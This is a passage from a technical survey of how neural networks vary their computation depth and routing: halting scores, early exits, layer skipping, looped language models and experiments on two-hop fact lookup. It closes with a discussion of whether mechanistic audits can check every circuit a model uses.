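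In one test, the network had to decide whether the number of 1s in a list of up to 64 values was odd. It was wrong almost 40% of the time without adaptive computation, but less than 5% of the time with adaptive computation and a small enough penalty. On ordinary text, the method improved predictions only slightly, but the network spent more steps at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict.

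*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) carried the method over from repeated steps to the layers of an image network. *PonderNet* (2021) changed the meaning of the score, which became the probability of stopping at this step if the network has not stopped already. Ouro, a family of language models that run one block of layers up to four times, uses scores of this kind. As *LoopRPT* (2026) sets out the formula, the probability of stopping at step $k$ of $K$ is

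$$p_k = \lambda_k \prod_{j<k}(1-\lambda_j) \quad \text{for } k < K,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the score, and the last step takes the remaining probability.

Suppose a 24-layer network has exits after layers 8, 16 and 24, and the first two scores are 0.5 and 0.6.

| Exit | Layers run | Score | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
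| 3 | 24 | None | 0.2 | 1 |

The expected number of layers is

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 16 + 0.2 \times 24 = 13.6.$$

If the network chooses its exit at random according to these probabilities, it runs 13.6 layers on average. More often, it stops when the running total of the probabilities reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 it runs 16 layers, and with a threshold of 0.9 it runs all 24. Graves's method would add the scores instead of the probabilities, reach 1.1 at the second exit and stop after 16 layers.

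### The average and the longest run

The expected depth can therefore be far below the depth the network actually runs. Graves reports an extreme case in which networks trained to minimise the expected number of steps learned a first score just below the threshold, then scores of zero, then a high score at the end. With scores of 0.98 at step 1, zero at steps 2 to 9 and 1 at step 10, the expected number of steps is 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network runs ten. The networks also learned much larger output values for the last step, which compensated for its tiny weight in the average.

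Trained language models can show a similar gap. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models that run one block up to eight times. These are their figures for two models with 370 million parameters:

| What training scored | Stopping threshold | Expected passes | Passes actually run | Passes for a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted mixture of the states from all passes | 90% | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
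| The prediction from each pass separately | 30% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first kind of training never scores the state from a single pass, so it does little to make that state usable on its own. When Wu and colleagues made such models predict from the last state alone, the loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the difference in loss between their smallest and largest models. Scoring every pass solved this problem, but the models stopped processing tokens early only when training also included a strong penalty favouring early stops.

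The average number of layers run per token does not show the maximum. Suppose 90% of tokens stop after 8 layers and 10% run all 24, for an average of 9.6. If each lookup in a chain takes two layers, a token that runs 24 layers can complete 12 successive lookups. A network that runs ten layers for every token has a slightly higher average but can complete only five. The hardest problem a network can solve in one run therefore depends on its maximum depth and on whether the stopping rule lets hard tokens reach that depth.

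The longest run also affects speed, because servers usually process many sequences in a batch, which keeps running until its last token stops. If each token has a 10% chance of needing all 24 layers, the chance that a batch of 32 tokens runs all 24 is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or 97%. The number of passes per token varied less in the work of Wu and colleagues. Their second model generated text about 1.6 times as fast as one that always runs eight passes, compared with 2.3 times if no token had to wait for another.

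### Stopping when the prediction is confident

A network can also stop without computing halting probabilities, by checking whether its current prediction is already confident. Guidez, Alpou and colleagues (2025), in *ERDE*, use such a rule in image classifiers:

1. Run the next block of layers.
2. Use a small classifier attached to that block to assign a probability to each class.
3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one class has most of the probability.
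4. Return the prediction if the entropy is no higher than a threshold. Otherwise, go on to the next block.

For three classes, the probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.15 and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have an entropy of 1.03. With a threshold of 0.5, an image with the first set of probabilities stops and one with the second continues. The last exit classifies every image that reaches it, whatever the entropy.

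This rule fails when an early exit is confident and wrong. To make that less likely, Guidez and colleagues use a larger network to help train the smaller one, and they train the early exits to be uncertain about images the larger network misclassifies. The resulting networks needed roughly 10–40% of the larger network's operations and lost little accuracy. Part of this saving comes from their smaller size, not from stopping early.

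CALM, a 2022 method for language models, lets each token stop at a different layer. To decide when to stop, it can use the confidence of the prediction, how little the hidden state is still changing, or the output of a trained classifier. However, attention in the deeper layers needs vectors called keys and values from each earlier token, and a token that stopped early has not computed them there. When Wu and colleagues left out the missing keys and values, their 370-million-parameter model did worse than a model that ran every token for the same number of passes. Reusing the token's last computed keys and values restored most of the advantage.

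### Skipping layers and competing for places

Early exit ends a token's computation, while layer skipping lets the token skip some layers and rejoin later. A network with 24 layers has 24 places to stop but $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations of layers to skip. A token that rejoins can also receive information, through attention, from tokens that went through the layers it skipped.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, give each block a fixed number of places, $k$. A router multiplies each token's hidden state $x_i$ by a learned vector to get a score $r_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the others keep their hidden states unchanged:

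$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if token } i \text{ has a place,}\\ x_i & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

Here, $f_i$ is the block's attention and MLP computation for token $i$, and $\tilde{X}$ contains only the tokens with places. Attention in that block therefore also excludes tokens without a place.

Suppose a block processes only the two highest-scoring tokens, and "The", "tower", "in" and "Paris" score 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The block processes "tower" and "Paris". If the score of "in" rose to 0.8, "in" would replace "tower", even though the hidden state of "tower" had not changed. An intervention on one token can therefore change another token's route within the same block.

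This causes a problem when the model generates text, because the router needs the score of "Paris" to determine whether "tower" is among the top two, and the model has not yet written "Paris". The problem does not arise during training, when the whole text is available. Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. One adds a training term that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed cutoff and the rest below it, which affects the language-modelling objective by 0.2–0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict which tokens will be selected, without affecting that objective.

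Both methods decide from the current token's state alone, and Raposo and colleagues report that predictions quickly reach 99% accuracy. But in their best setting, the layer processes only 256 of 2,048 tokens, so always guessing "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time. The predictor also reads the same hidden state as the router. Its accuracy shows that the selection of tokens is mostly predictable at that layer, which is a much weaker result than predicting the route from the prompt.

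In a 24-block model where every second block processes only 12.5% of the tokens, the average token would go through 12 + 12 × 0.125 = 13.5 blocks, while a single token could go through anywhere from 12 to 24. Because each restricted block processes a fixed share of the tokens, the total is the same for easy and hard texts of equal length. Some of these models matched ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation, and ran over 50% faster per step when generating text.

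### HeRo and the record of earlier choices

Most layer-skipping routers read only the current hidden state. HeRo, the method of Lin and colleagues introduced earlier, also keeps a memory of the route so far. At each layer where there is a choice, its router combines a compressed copy of the hidden state with six numbers. Two give the router's position among the layers, two describe the size and direction of the latest change in the hidden state, and two summarise the router's earlier scores. The router uses the result to look up relevant entries in the memory, makes the choice, and adds a new entry.

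The choice depends on the sum of two numbers, one computed from the history and one from the hidden state alone. A sigmoid turns the sum into a gate between 0 and 1. The layer runs the full MLP if the gate is at least 0.5 and the small substitute otherwise. If the hidden state contributes 0.5 and the history contributes −0.8, the gate is 0.43 and the layer runs the substitute. Without the history's contribution, the gate would have been 0.62 and the layer would have run the full MLP.

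The history is useful because the training objective penalises the square of a token's total gate values. Raising the total from 4 to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds 21. Whether another MLP is worth the added penalty therefore depends on how many the token has already used, and there is no obvious reason for the hidden state to record that number.

Lin and colleagues compared HeRo with six methods that remove the same parts for every input and four that choose parts dynamically. SkipGPT-RT, which trains routers for attention and MLP layers separately, came second throughout.

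| Model and target | HeRo: parameters bypassed | HeRo: performance kept | SkipGPT-RT: parameters bypassed | SkipGPT-RT: performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, 25% | 26.9% | 100.2% | 25.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 40% | 38.8% | 97.0% | 40.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2-7B, 25% | 27.9% | 94.4% | 25.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2-13B, 25% | 28.4% | 94.5% | 25.4% | 92.4% |

The 100.2% combines any loss from skipping layers with any gain from training. HeRo's substitutes learn from about 939,000 training examples, and this training can raise scores by itself. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the original Llama 3.1-8B scored 67.6 and HeRo scored 70.6, but the same kind of training without any skipping gave 77.5.

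Removing the history branch gives the best evidence on whether the current state is enough. Without that branch, average performance fell by 2.7% at almost the same rate of skipping. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.1 to 79.4, and the model solved nine fewer of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Scores on three of the nine benchmarks rose slightly.

These numbers fit the earlier suggestion that a small router cannot easily recover the route from the hidden state, but removing the history branch also removes information about the layer. HeRo uses the same router weights at every layer, so without that branch the router has no explicit input identifying the current layer. Removing only the numbers for position and recent changes made results 2.4% worse, nearly as much as removing the whole branch. Some of the benefit may therefore come from identifying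 the layer rather than from the history.

### Repeating one block

Looped models such as Ouro run the same weights on every pass, so they could chain lookups without the copies that other networks need at several depths.

Huginn, another looped model, stops when two successive passes give nearly the same prediction, without a trained halting head. Ouro has a trained gate, but Pagadala (2026) found in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that Ouro's released code runs all four passes and then selects which pass's output to use for each token. The gate therefore saves no computation in that code.

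Trained gates are also not clearly better than simple stopping rules. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, using at most six passes. One group was trained with fixed weights on the loss from each pass and, after training, stopped when the prediction was confident. The best model in this group reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 passes. Models trained together with a gate, with the same emphasis on early passes, needed an average of at least 2.8 passes to reach 95% accuracy and never reached 98%.

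Popescu and colleagues attribute the difference to the gate's effect on training. Its probabilities also set how much each pass counts towards the loss, so the gate affects how every pass is trained. New gates fitted to the finished fixed-weight models worked well, which suggests that the gate's design was not the main problem. On Ouro, which was already trained, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of 12 comparisons and used fewer passes in seven.

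Which method saves more computation can also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe on three benchmarks, allowing each to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the data used to choose thresholds. When a statistical upper bound on the loss also had to stay within one point, the probe saved 5.3 percentage points more computation than the gate. Without that requirement, the gate saved 2.2 points more. The probe was not shown to be better than an untrained rule that compares successive predictions, and on one unfamiliar benchmark the probe stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

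### Whether harder inputs get more depth

Some networks give more depth to the inputs that need it. In the arithmetic models of Popescu and colleagues, predictions for expressions with more operations stayed uncertain for more passes, and the trained gates moved probability towards later exits for those expressions. Wu and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by shuffling the halting head's pass counts among tokens. This kept the total computation the same but raised the loss from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte. The halting head had therefore been giving more passes to the tokens that needed them, though the gain was small.

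Other looped models show almost no adjustment. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight of them on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The most likely token changed between passes about as often on the hardest problems as on the easiest, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token. In six of the models, 76–89% of generated tokens stayed the same after the first pass. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

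An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so researchers estimate its effective depth, the number of layers that contribute substantially. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared everyday reasoning, school mathematics and competition mathematics. By one measure, Qwen2.5-32B switched from building new features to refining existing ones at layers 43, 46 and 46 of 64, respectively. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) likewise found no increase in effective depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps. These measures are crude. One that Hu and colleagues used gave a 28-layer model an effective depth of 20 for everyday reasoning, 1 for school mathematics and 24 for competition mathematics.

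Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found some adaptive use of depth in a more controlled task. The model reads a story containing a chain of two to ten family relations and has to name the resulting relation in a single token. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, plausible answers appeared a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

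The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after Curth and colleagues trained all their weights on the task. Correct answers appeared in later layers for longer chains, but accuracy fell on chains of 11 to 15 relations. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had already used all their depth on the chain lengths they were trained on. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the models kept their accuracy on the longer chains, but their answers appeared at about the same layer whatever the length.

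The results may conflict partly because Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and most tokens in the solution to a hard problem may be easy to predict. A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle a harder problem by writing more tokens, each with the usual depth. The family task prevents this by allowing only one token for the answer.

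## Routing inside transformers that have no router

In a dense transformer, meaning one without experts or skipped layers, the attention weights and the gates of the MLP neurons determine the routing. Each layer computes both from the current hidden state, so its routing can depend on the results of earlier layers. Experiments must determine whether trained models use this ability to look up one fact with the result of another.

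### How attention and MLP layers choose

An attention head multiplies each hidden state $h_j$ by trained matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. At position $i$, it adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{m}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of entries in a query and $W_O$ is another trained matrix. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it brings back.

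Suppose a head at the end of the Eiffel Tower question gives high scores to words that carry a country feature. "Tower" scores 4, because an earlier layer has added the France feature there, and two other words score 1 and 0. The head gives them weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If an experimenter deletes the France feature and the score of "Tower" falls to 0, its weight drops to 0.21 and the head reads mostly from the word that scored 1. If the experimenter replaces France with Egypt instead, the score of "Tower" may stay at 4. If it does, the head reads from the same place but retrieves a different country, and checking only the attention weights would miss the change.

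Information about the country next reaches an MLP layer. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by a gate $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The gate is 0.98 at $z = 2$ and 0.02 at $z = -2$. Neither these gates nor the attention weights are ever exactly zero, so the active set of a dense transformer always depends on a threshold.

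### Reading the intermediate answer

A two-hop question takes two lookups, linked by an entity called the bridge. France is the bridge in the Eiffel Tower question. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge in prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded prompts that a model could complete without the song's title or without the word "performer", since the model could use a shortcut for those.

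To read a hidden state, they copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and checked which entity the model described. These are the results for prompts that the models completed correctly, with the average layer at which each entity first became readable:

| Model | Bridge, at the end of the title | Bridge, at the last word | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
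| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

The bridge appears at the title several layers before the answer appears at the last word, as expected if the model does one lookup and then the other. The middle column fits this explanation less well, because in the three LLaMA models shown, the answer becomes readable at the last word slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge does. The averages cover different prompts, but they leave open the possibility that the second lookup does not need "John Lennon" to be readable at the last word.

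Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the title to the last word, which helped them trace where information moves between the two. They then took prompts that a model had failed although it could recall both facts, and copied the hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the lookup could run again. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The figure is an upper limit on what such a method could achieve in practice, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs.

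Both interventions change whether or when information arrives, but neither replaces John Lennon with another performer. They therefore don't test whether a different bridge entity would lead the model to a different fact.

### Replacing the intermediate answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made that replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the MLP layers, with features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and used it to identify groups of features for Dallas, Texas and capitals. Then they changed those features in the original model.

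Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the later features for saying "Austin", but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues also found California features by asking the same question about Oakland. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the second lookup must have used the intermediate result.

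Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement was not a US state, so the second lookup may need its key in a particular form. The model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The experiment shows that such routing occurs in this model, but not how often.

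Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran a much larger test in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They used prompts such as an unfinished sentence to be completed with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A model should infer "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". They paired each prompt with another involving the same relation but a different intermediate concept. Without changing the prompt, they removed the direction for its intermediate concept from the hidden state and added the direction for the paired prompt's concept.

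They tried 2,400 such swaps in each of five models. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the partner's answer entered the model's ten likeliest answers and the original answer dropped out, using whichever of their two ways of finding directions did better in four of the five models:

| Model | Replace the concept | Only add the new one | Only remove the old one | Add a random direction |
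|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.0 | 29.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.2 | 26.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.9 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.4 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Simply removing the old concept often pushed the original answer out of the top ten, where it stayed in only 30–43% of trials. The models therefore relied on the concept and did not merely represent it.

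However, a place in the top ten is a generous standard. The direction for "black hole" might also make "event horizon" more likely by association, whatever the question. Applying the same swap under several questions would distinguish association from lookup. Gong and colleagues measured the answers but not which heads and neurons produced them, so their evidence about the later route is indirect.

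One swap can redirect many kinds of lookup only if the lookups read their keys in a shared format. Such a format would spare the network from storing a separate translation for every link between circuits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) offers evidence that one exists. It describes a family of directions, each tied to a word the model might say later, and finds that they connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. Suppressing these directions leaves the model's writing fluent but impairs its more complex internal reasoning. The directions are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly represent the next word. If later circuits take their keys from this format, most of the choosing probably happens in the middle layers.

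### Why known facts do not always combine

Models that can chain two facts often fail to do so. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. They built chains of real facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and kept a chain only if the model answered each of its steps correctly when asked separately. In another condition they stated the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains. These are the results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

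| Facts in the chain | Recalled from memory | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | Not given here | At least 94% |
| 4 or more | At most 12% | Falls with length (Kimi: 81% at 4, 29% at 6) |

These scores measure only behaviour, so a correct answer could still come from a shortcut. The failures are still informative because the models had learned every fact they needed.

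The gap may come from where a network stores its facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. The training data contained all the single facts but only some of the two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had served as a second step during training, but it never learned to use a fact that way if the fact had appeared only on its own.

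The first lookup worked in either case, and the bridge was readable by layer 5. To check whether the model used the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact, such as France as the country of the Louvre instead of the Eiffel Tower. Late in training, the model still answered correctly after this swap, while random noise in the same place hurt its performance. Because the swap kept the same entity, it shows that the two versions of France are interchangeable but doesn't test whether another country would redirect the lookup.

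The problem was in the upper layers. When the model answers a one-hop question about France, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, France does not appear until layer 5, above the layers that store its capital. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the bottom four and top four layers share their weights, so that both could do the same lookups. The model then generalised to every type of two-hop question. An ordinary transformer can solve the problem by storing a second copy of the fact higher up, so chaining lookups at several depths takes extra storage.

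This account also fits older results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Pretraining may have stored the natural fact in more layers.

When facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't need to have stored them, but it still has to learn to chain them. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The layout of the facts also matters. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour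 of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40%.

With longer chains, it is also unclear whether models take the steps in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read hidden states in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on chains of up to four facts. For two-fact chains in Llama 3, the bridge became readable at the subject's name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last word at layer 10.1. For four-fact chains, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

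Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many plausible entities at once and that later attention layers select among them. When they added noise to individual activations, they found that early recall at the last word affects the answer, especially in weaker models. They did not swap one bridge entity for another in these tests. They analysed only questions the model had answered correctly, which may favour memorised combinations on long chains. Their result is a good reason not to infer the order of computation from two-hop questions alone, but it is compatible with a model that uses the bridge entity when it cannot readily guess the answer.

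### The cost of following a chain

Theorists study this difficulty as function composition, the task of computing $f(g(x))$ from descriptions of two functions $g$ and $f$ and an input $x$. In the Eiffel Tower question, $g$ maps a landmark to its country and $f$ maps a country to its capital. Repeating such steps is called pointer chasing, and the chain of numbered cells described earlier is an example.

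In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou prove a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose the prompt lists both functions, each with $n$ possible inputs, and the layer has $H$ heads, hidden states with $d$ entries and numbers of $p$ bits. If

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

the layer must get some cases wrong. The last position knows $x$ but not $g(x)$, since no earlier layer has looked it up. It therefore has to collect information about $f$ without knowing which entry it needs. The left-hand side is the number of bits the heads can carry, and the right-hand side is roughly the number needed to describe all of $f$. With 12 heads, 768 entries and 16-bit numbers, the limit applies once $n$ exceeds about 11,000.

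A second layer gets around this argument, because its queries can depend on $g(x)$. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extend the limit to deeper models in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proving that for any fixed number of layers $L$, a transformer needs a width that grows as some power of the prompt's length to compose $L$ functions in sequence. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to decoders, in which each token can read only from earlier ones, and only when the model answers without writing intermediate steps.

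The depth needed to follow a chain of pointers can grow with only the logarithm of the chain's length. Suppose every cell in a list points to another cell. In one layer, each cell can copy the pointer of the cell it points to, so that every pointer now jumps two steps. The next layer makes the jumps four steps long, and the one after that eight. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) applies this doubling to a task in which the model repeatedly finds the previous occurrence of a token and moves to the token that followed it. The paper shows that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ steps.

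They also prove that depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ if the chain's length grows as a power of the prompt's length, the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than the prompt's length, and a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture concerns the number of communication rounds that machines with limited memory need to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones.

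Doubling still depends on intermediate results, since each layer reads from the cells that the previous layer's pointers lead to. It saves depth by following the chains from every cell at once, including cells that were not queried.

These theorems concern functions written out in the prompt, which is the easier case for the models that Detkov and colleagues tested. They cannot explain why a model fails to combine two facts stored in its weights. They also do not explain Kimi's 29% on six-fact chains in the prompt, since in the task of Sanford and colleagues, doubling would need only four layers for a chain of that length. The models seem to be limited more by what they learn in training here than by what their architecture allows.

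### What the network settles early

A network might make most of its routing choices near the start, even if it makes some late. Gibson, who devised the ping-pong construction, points to GPT-2 Small, which has a rough summary of the previous 50 tokens after its first attention layer. The summary can indicate that a text is about the First World War, uses British spelling or is formal. Gibson argues that this is plenty of information for switching circuits off.

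Gibson's other evidence is that models recognise an entity before they look up facts about it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found feature directions that indicate whether a model knows a given athlete or film. Pushing the hidden state along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it did not. This also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. According to Gibson, a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small recognises the entity, while the lookup it controls is far more complicated.

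Such a gate can be easy to predict even when it depends on an intermediate result, like the on-indicator that each layer recomputes. It controls whether a lookup happens without determining what the lookup returns. For example, a gate at the words "Eiffel Tower" can open the landmark lookup immediately, but nothing at that point indicates that the model should prepare the capital of France in particular.

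Linsefors doubts that a network can rule out much at the start, partly because every step, including attention, adds noise if the network uses superposition. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a summary can rule out most circuits and still leave too many. If it eliminated 99% of the 62,500 circuits in the earlier example, 625 would remain, but only 250 fit side by side without sharing neurons. The network would still need later results to choose among them.

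In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tried to measure what such choices depend on in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. He replaced one MLP layer at a time with the best-fitting linear map, which has no gates, and recorded how much worse the model predicted each token. He then trained small classifiers to identify the tokens for which the original layer mattered. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen token for which the layer mattered above one for which it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

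| Information given to the classifier | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.536 | 0.579 | 0.609 |
| Hidden state minus the token's embedding ("context") | 0.538 | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| Token's embedding alone | 0.533 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| Type of token | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.607 |

Balogh's figures are too weak to support the conclusion that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and not on the token. The best classifier ranks a pair correctly only 61% of the time, against 57% for the embedding alone, and simply knowing the type of token works as well as knowing the context. Part of the problem is that Balogh labeled the tokens by splitting them at the median loss, which was only 0.003 in layer 12, so many tokens fell on one side or the other almost by chance.

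A separate test gives better evidence that the need for the nonlinearity doesn't follow a fixed list of tokens. Balogh identified 221 tokens that seemed to need layer 12's nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 he could check in other articles, only 47 still seemed to need it. But the "context" in these experiments is whatever earlier layers have added to the embedding. It mixes information that takes little computation to get from neighbouring words with results that take many layers to compute. So even if context predicted when the nonlinearity is needed, that would not show that routing is decided partway through the network.

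Removing the gates from layer 8 alone raised perplexity by 1.6%, and removing them from the last layer raised it by 12.3%. Replacing 12 middle layers together, before any retraining, raised it by 246%. Each layer's gates are nearly dispensable while the other layers keep theirs, perhaps because those layers can do similar work. Average perplexity on ordinary text is also a poor measure of the effect on factual lookups, because few tokens require them. In layer 12, the linear map barely changed the loss on the median token, but for one token in 20 it raised the loss by at least 0.45, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by more than a third.

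## Checking a model's mechanisms when the route can change

A mechanistic audit is a claim about which mechanisms produce a behaviour and over which inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, $f_M(x)$ its output when only the mechanisms in a set $M$ run, and $X$ a set of inputs. For the behaviour in question, the audit claims that

$$f_M(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls a circuit local if it must work on a finite list of known inputs, and global if it must work on all possible inputs. A local audit of the Eiffel Tower question might cover the landmark circuit and the capital-of-France circuit. An audit of landmark questions in general must also cover the other capital circuits and how the network selects among them.

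### The case for checking every circuit

In one hopeful argument from 2026, a language model is a giant lookup table of shallow circuits. The argument has three premises. First, the number of circuits is finite. Its proponent guesses, very speculatively, that a trillion-parameter model has fewer than a quadrillion. Second, each circuit is shallow, because one pass through the network limits the number of steps. Third, a shallow process chooses which circuits run, using features of the problem that the model can compute in parallel. If so, training could strengthen, weaken or delete circuits one by one, and safety training could check nearly all of them with enough computation.

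The premise about the number of circuits is the safest. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 16 trillion bits, so they could not store a quadrillion independent circuits even at one bit per circuit. A system that tested a million circuits per second would take about 32 years to test a quadrillion, and a thousand such systems would take about 12 days. But this calculation requires a list of the circuits, and it counts only stored circuits, not the sequences in which they can run.

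Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of finding a small set of neurons that reproduces an MLP's output. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or if various kinds of approximate answer are accepted. These are worst-case results, so the problem may be easier for trained networks.

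A less strict kind of circuit is much easier to find. Suppose an auditor switches off a network's neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The behaviour is present at the start and gone at the end, so at some step switching off one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a step in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that step form a working circuit that breaks when the next neuron is switched off. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal, and they may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

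The evidence on how models choose circuits is mixed. Some gates, such as those that recognise a familiar name, seem to open early. But when researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model looked up a different capital, so a later lookup depended on an earlier result. The argument relies on behavioural evidence that models often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure. Because this evidence comes from what models write over many passes, it is weak evidence about how a single pass selects its circuits. Written reasoning also lets each pass build on the last, which the proponent concedes makes the picture worse.

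Commenters on the argument objected that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. One compared the circuits to logic gates, which are individually trivial but together can run any program. Another asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned. One circuit might look up a person's employer, for instance, and another a company's address. Each would pass its own test, but together they can locate someone. If the network chooses circuits partway through its computation, the second lookup starts only when the first has returned a company, so the test has to run the two in sequence. Training on whole answers exercises the combinations that occur in training, but it gives much less assurance about the others.

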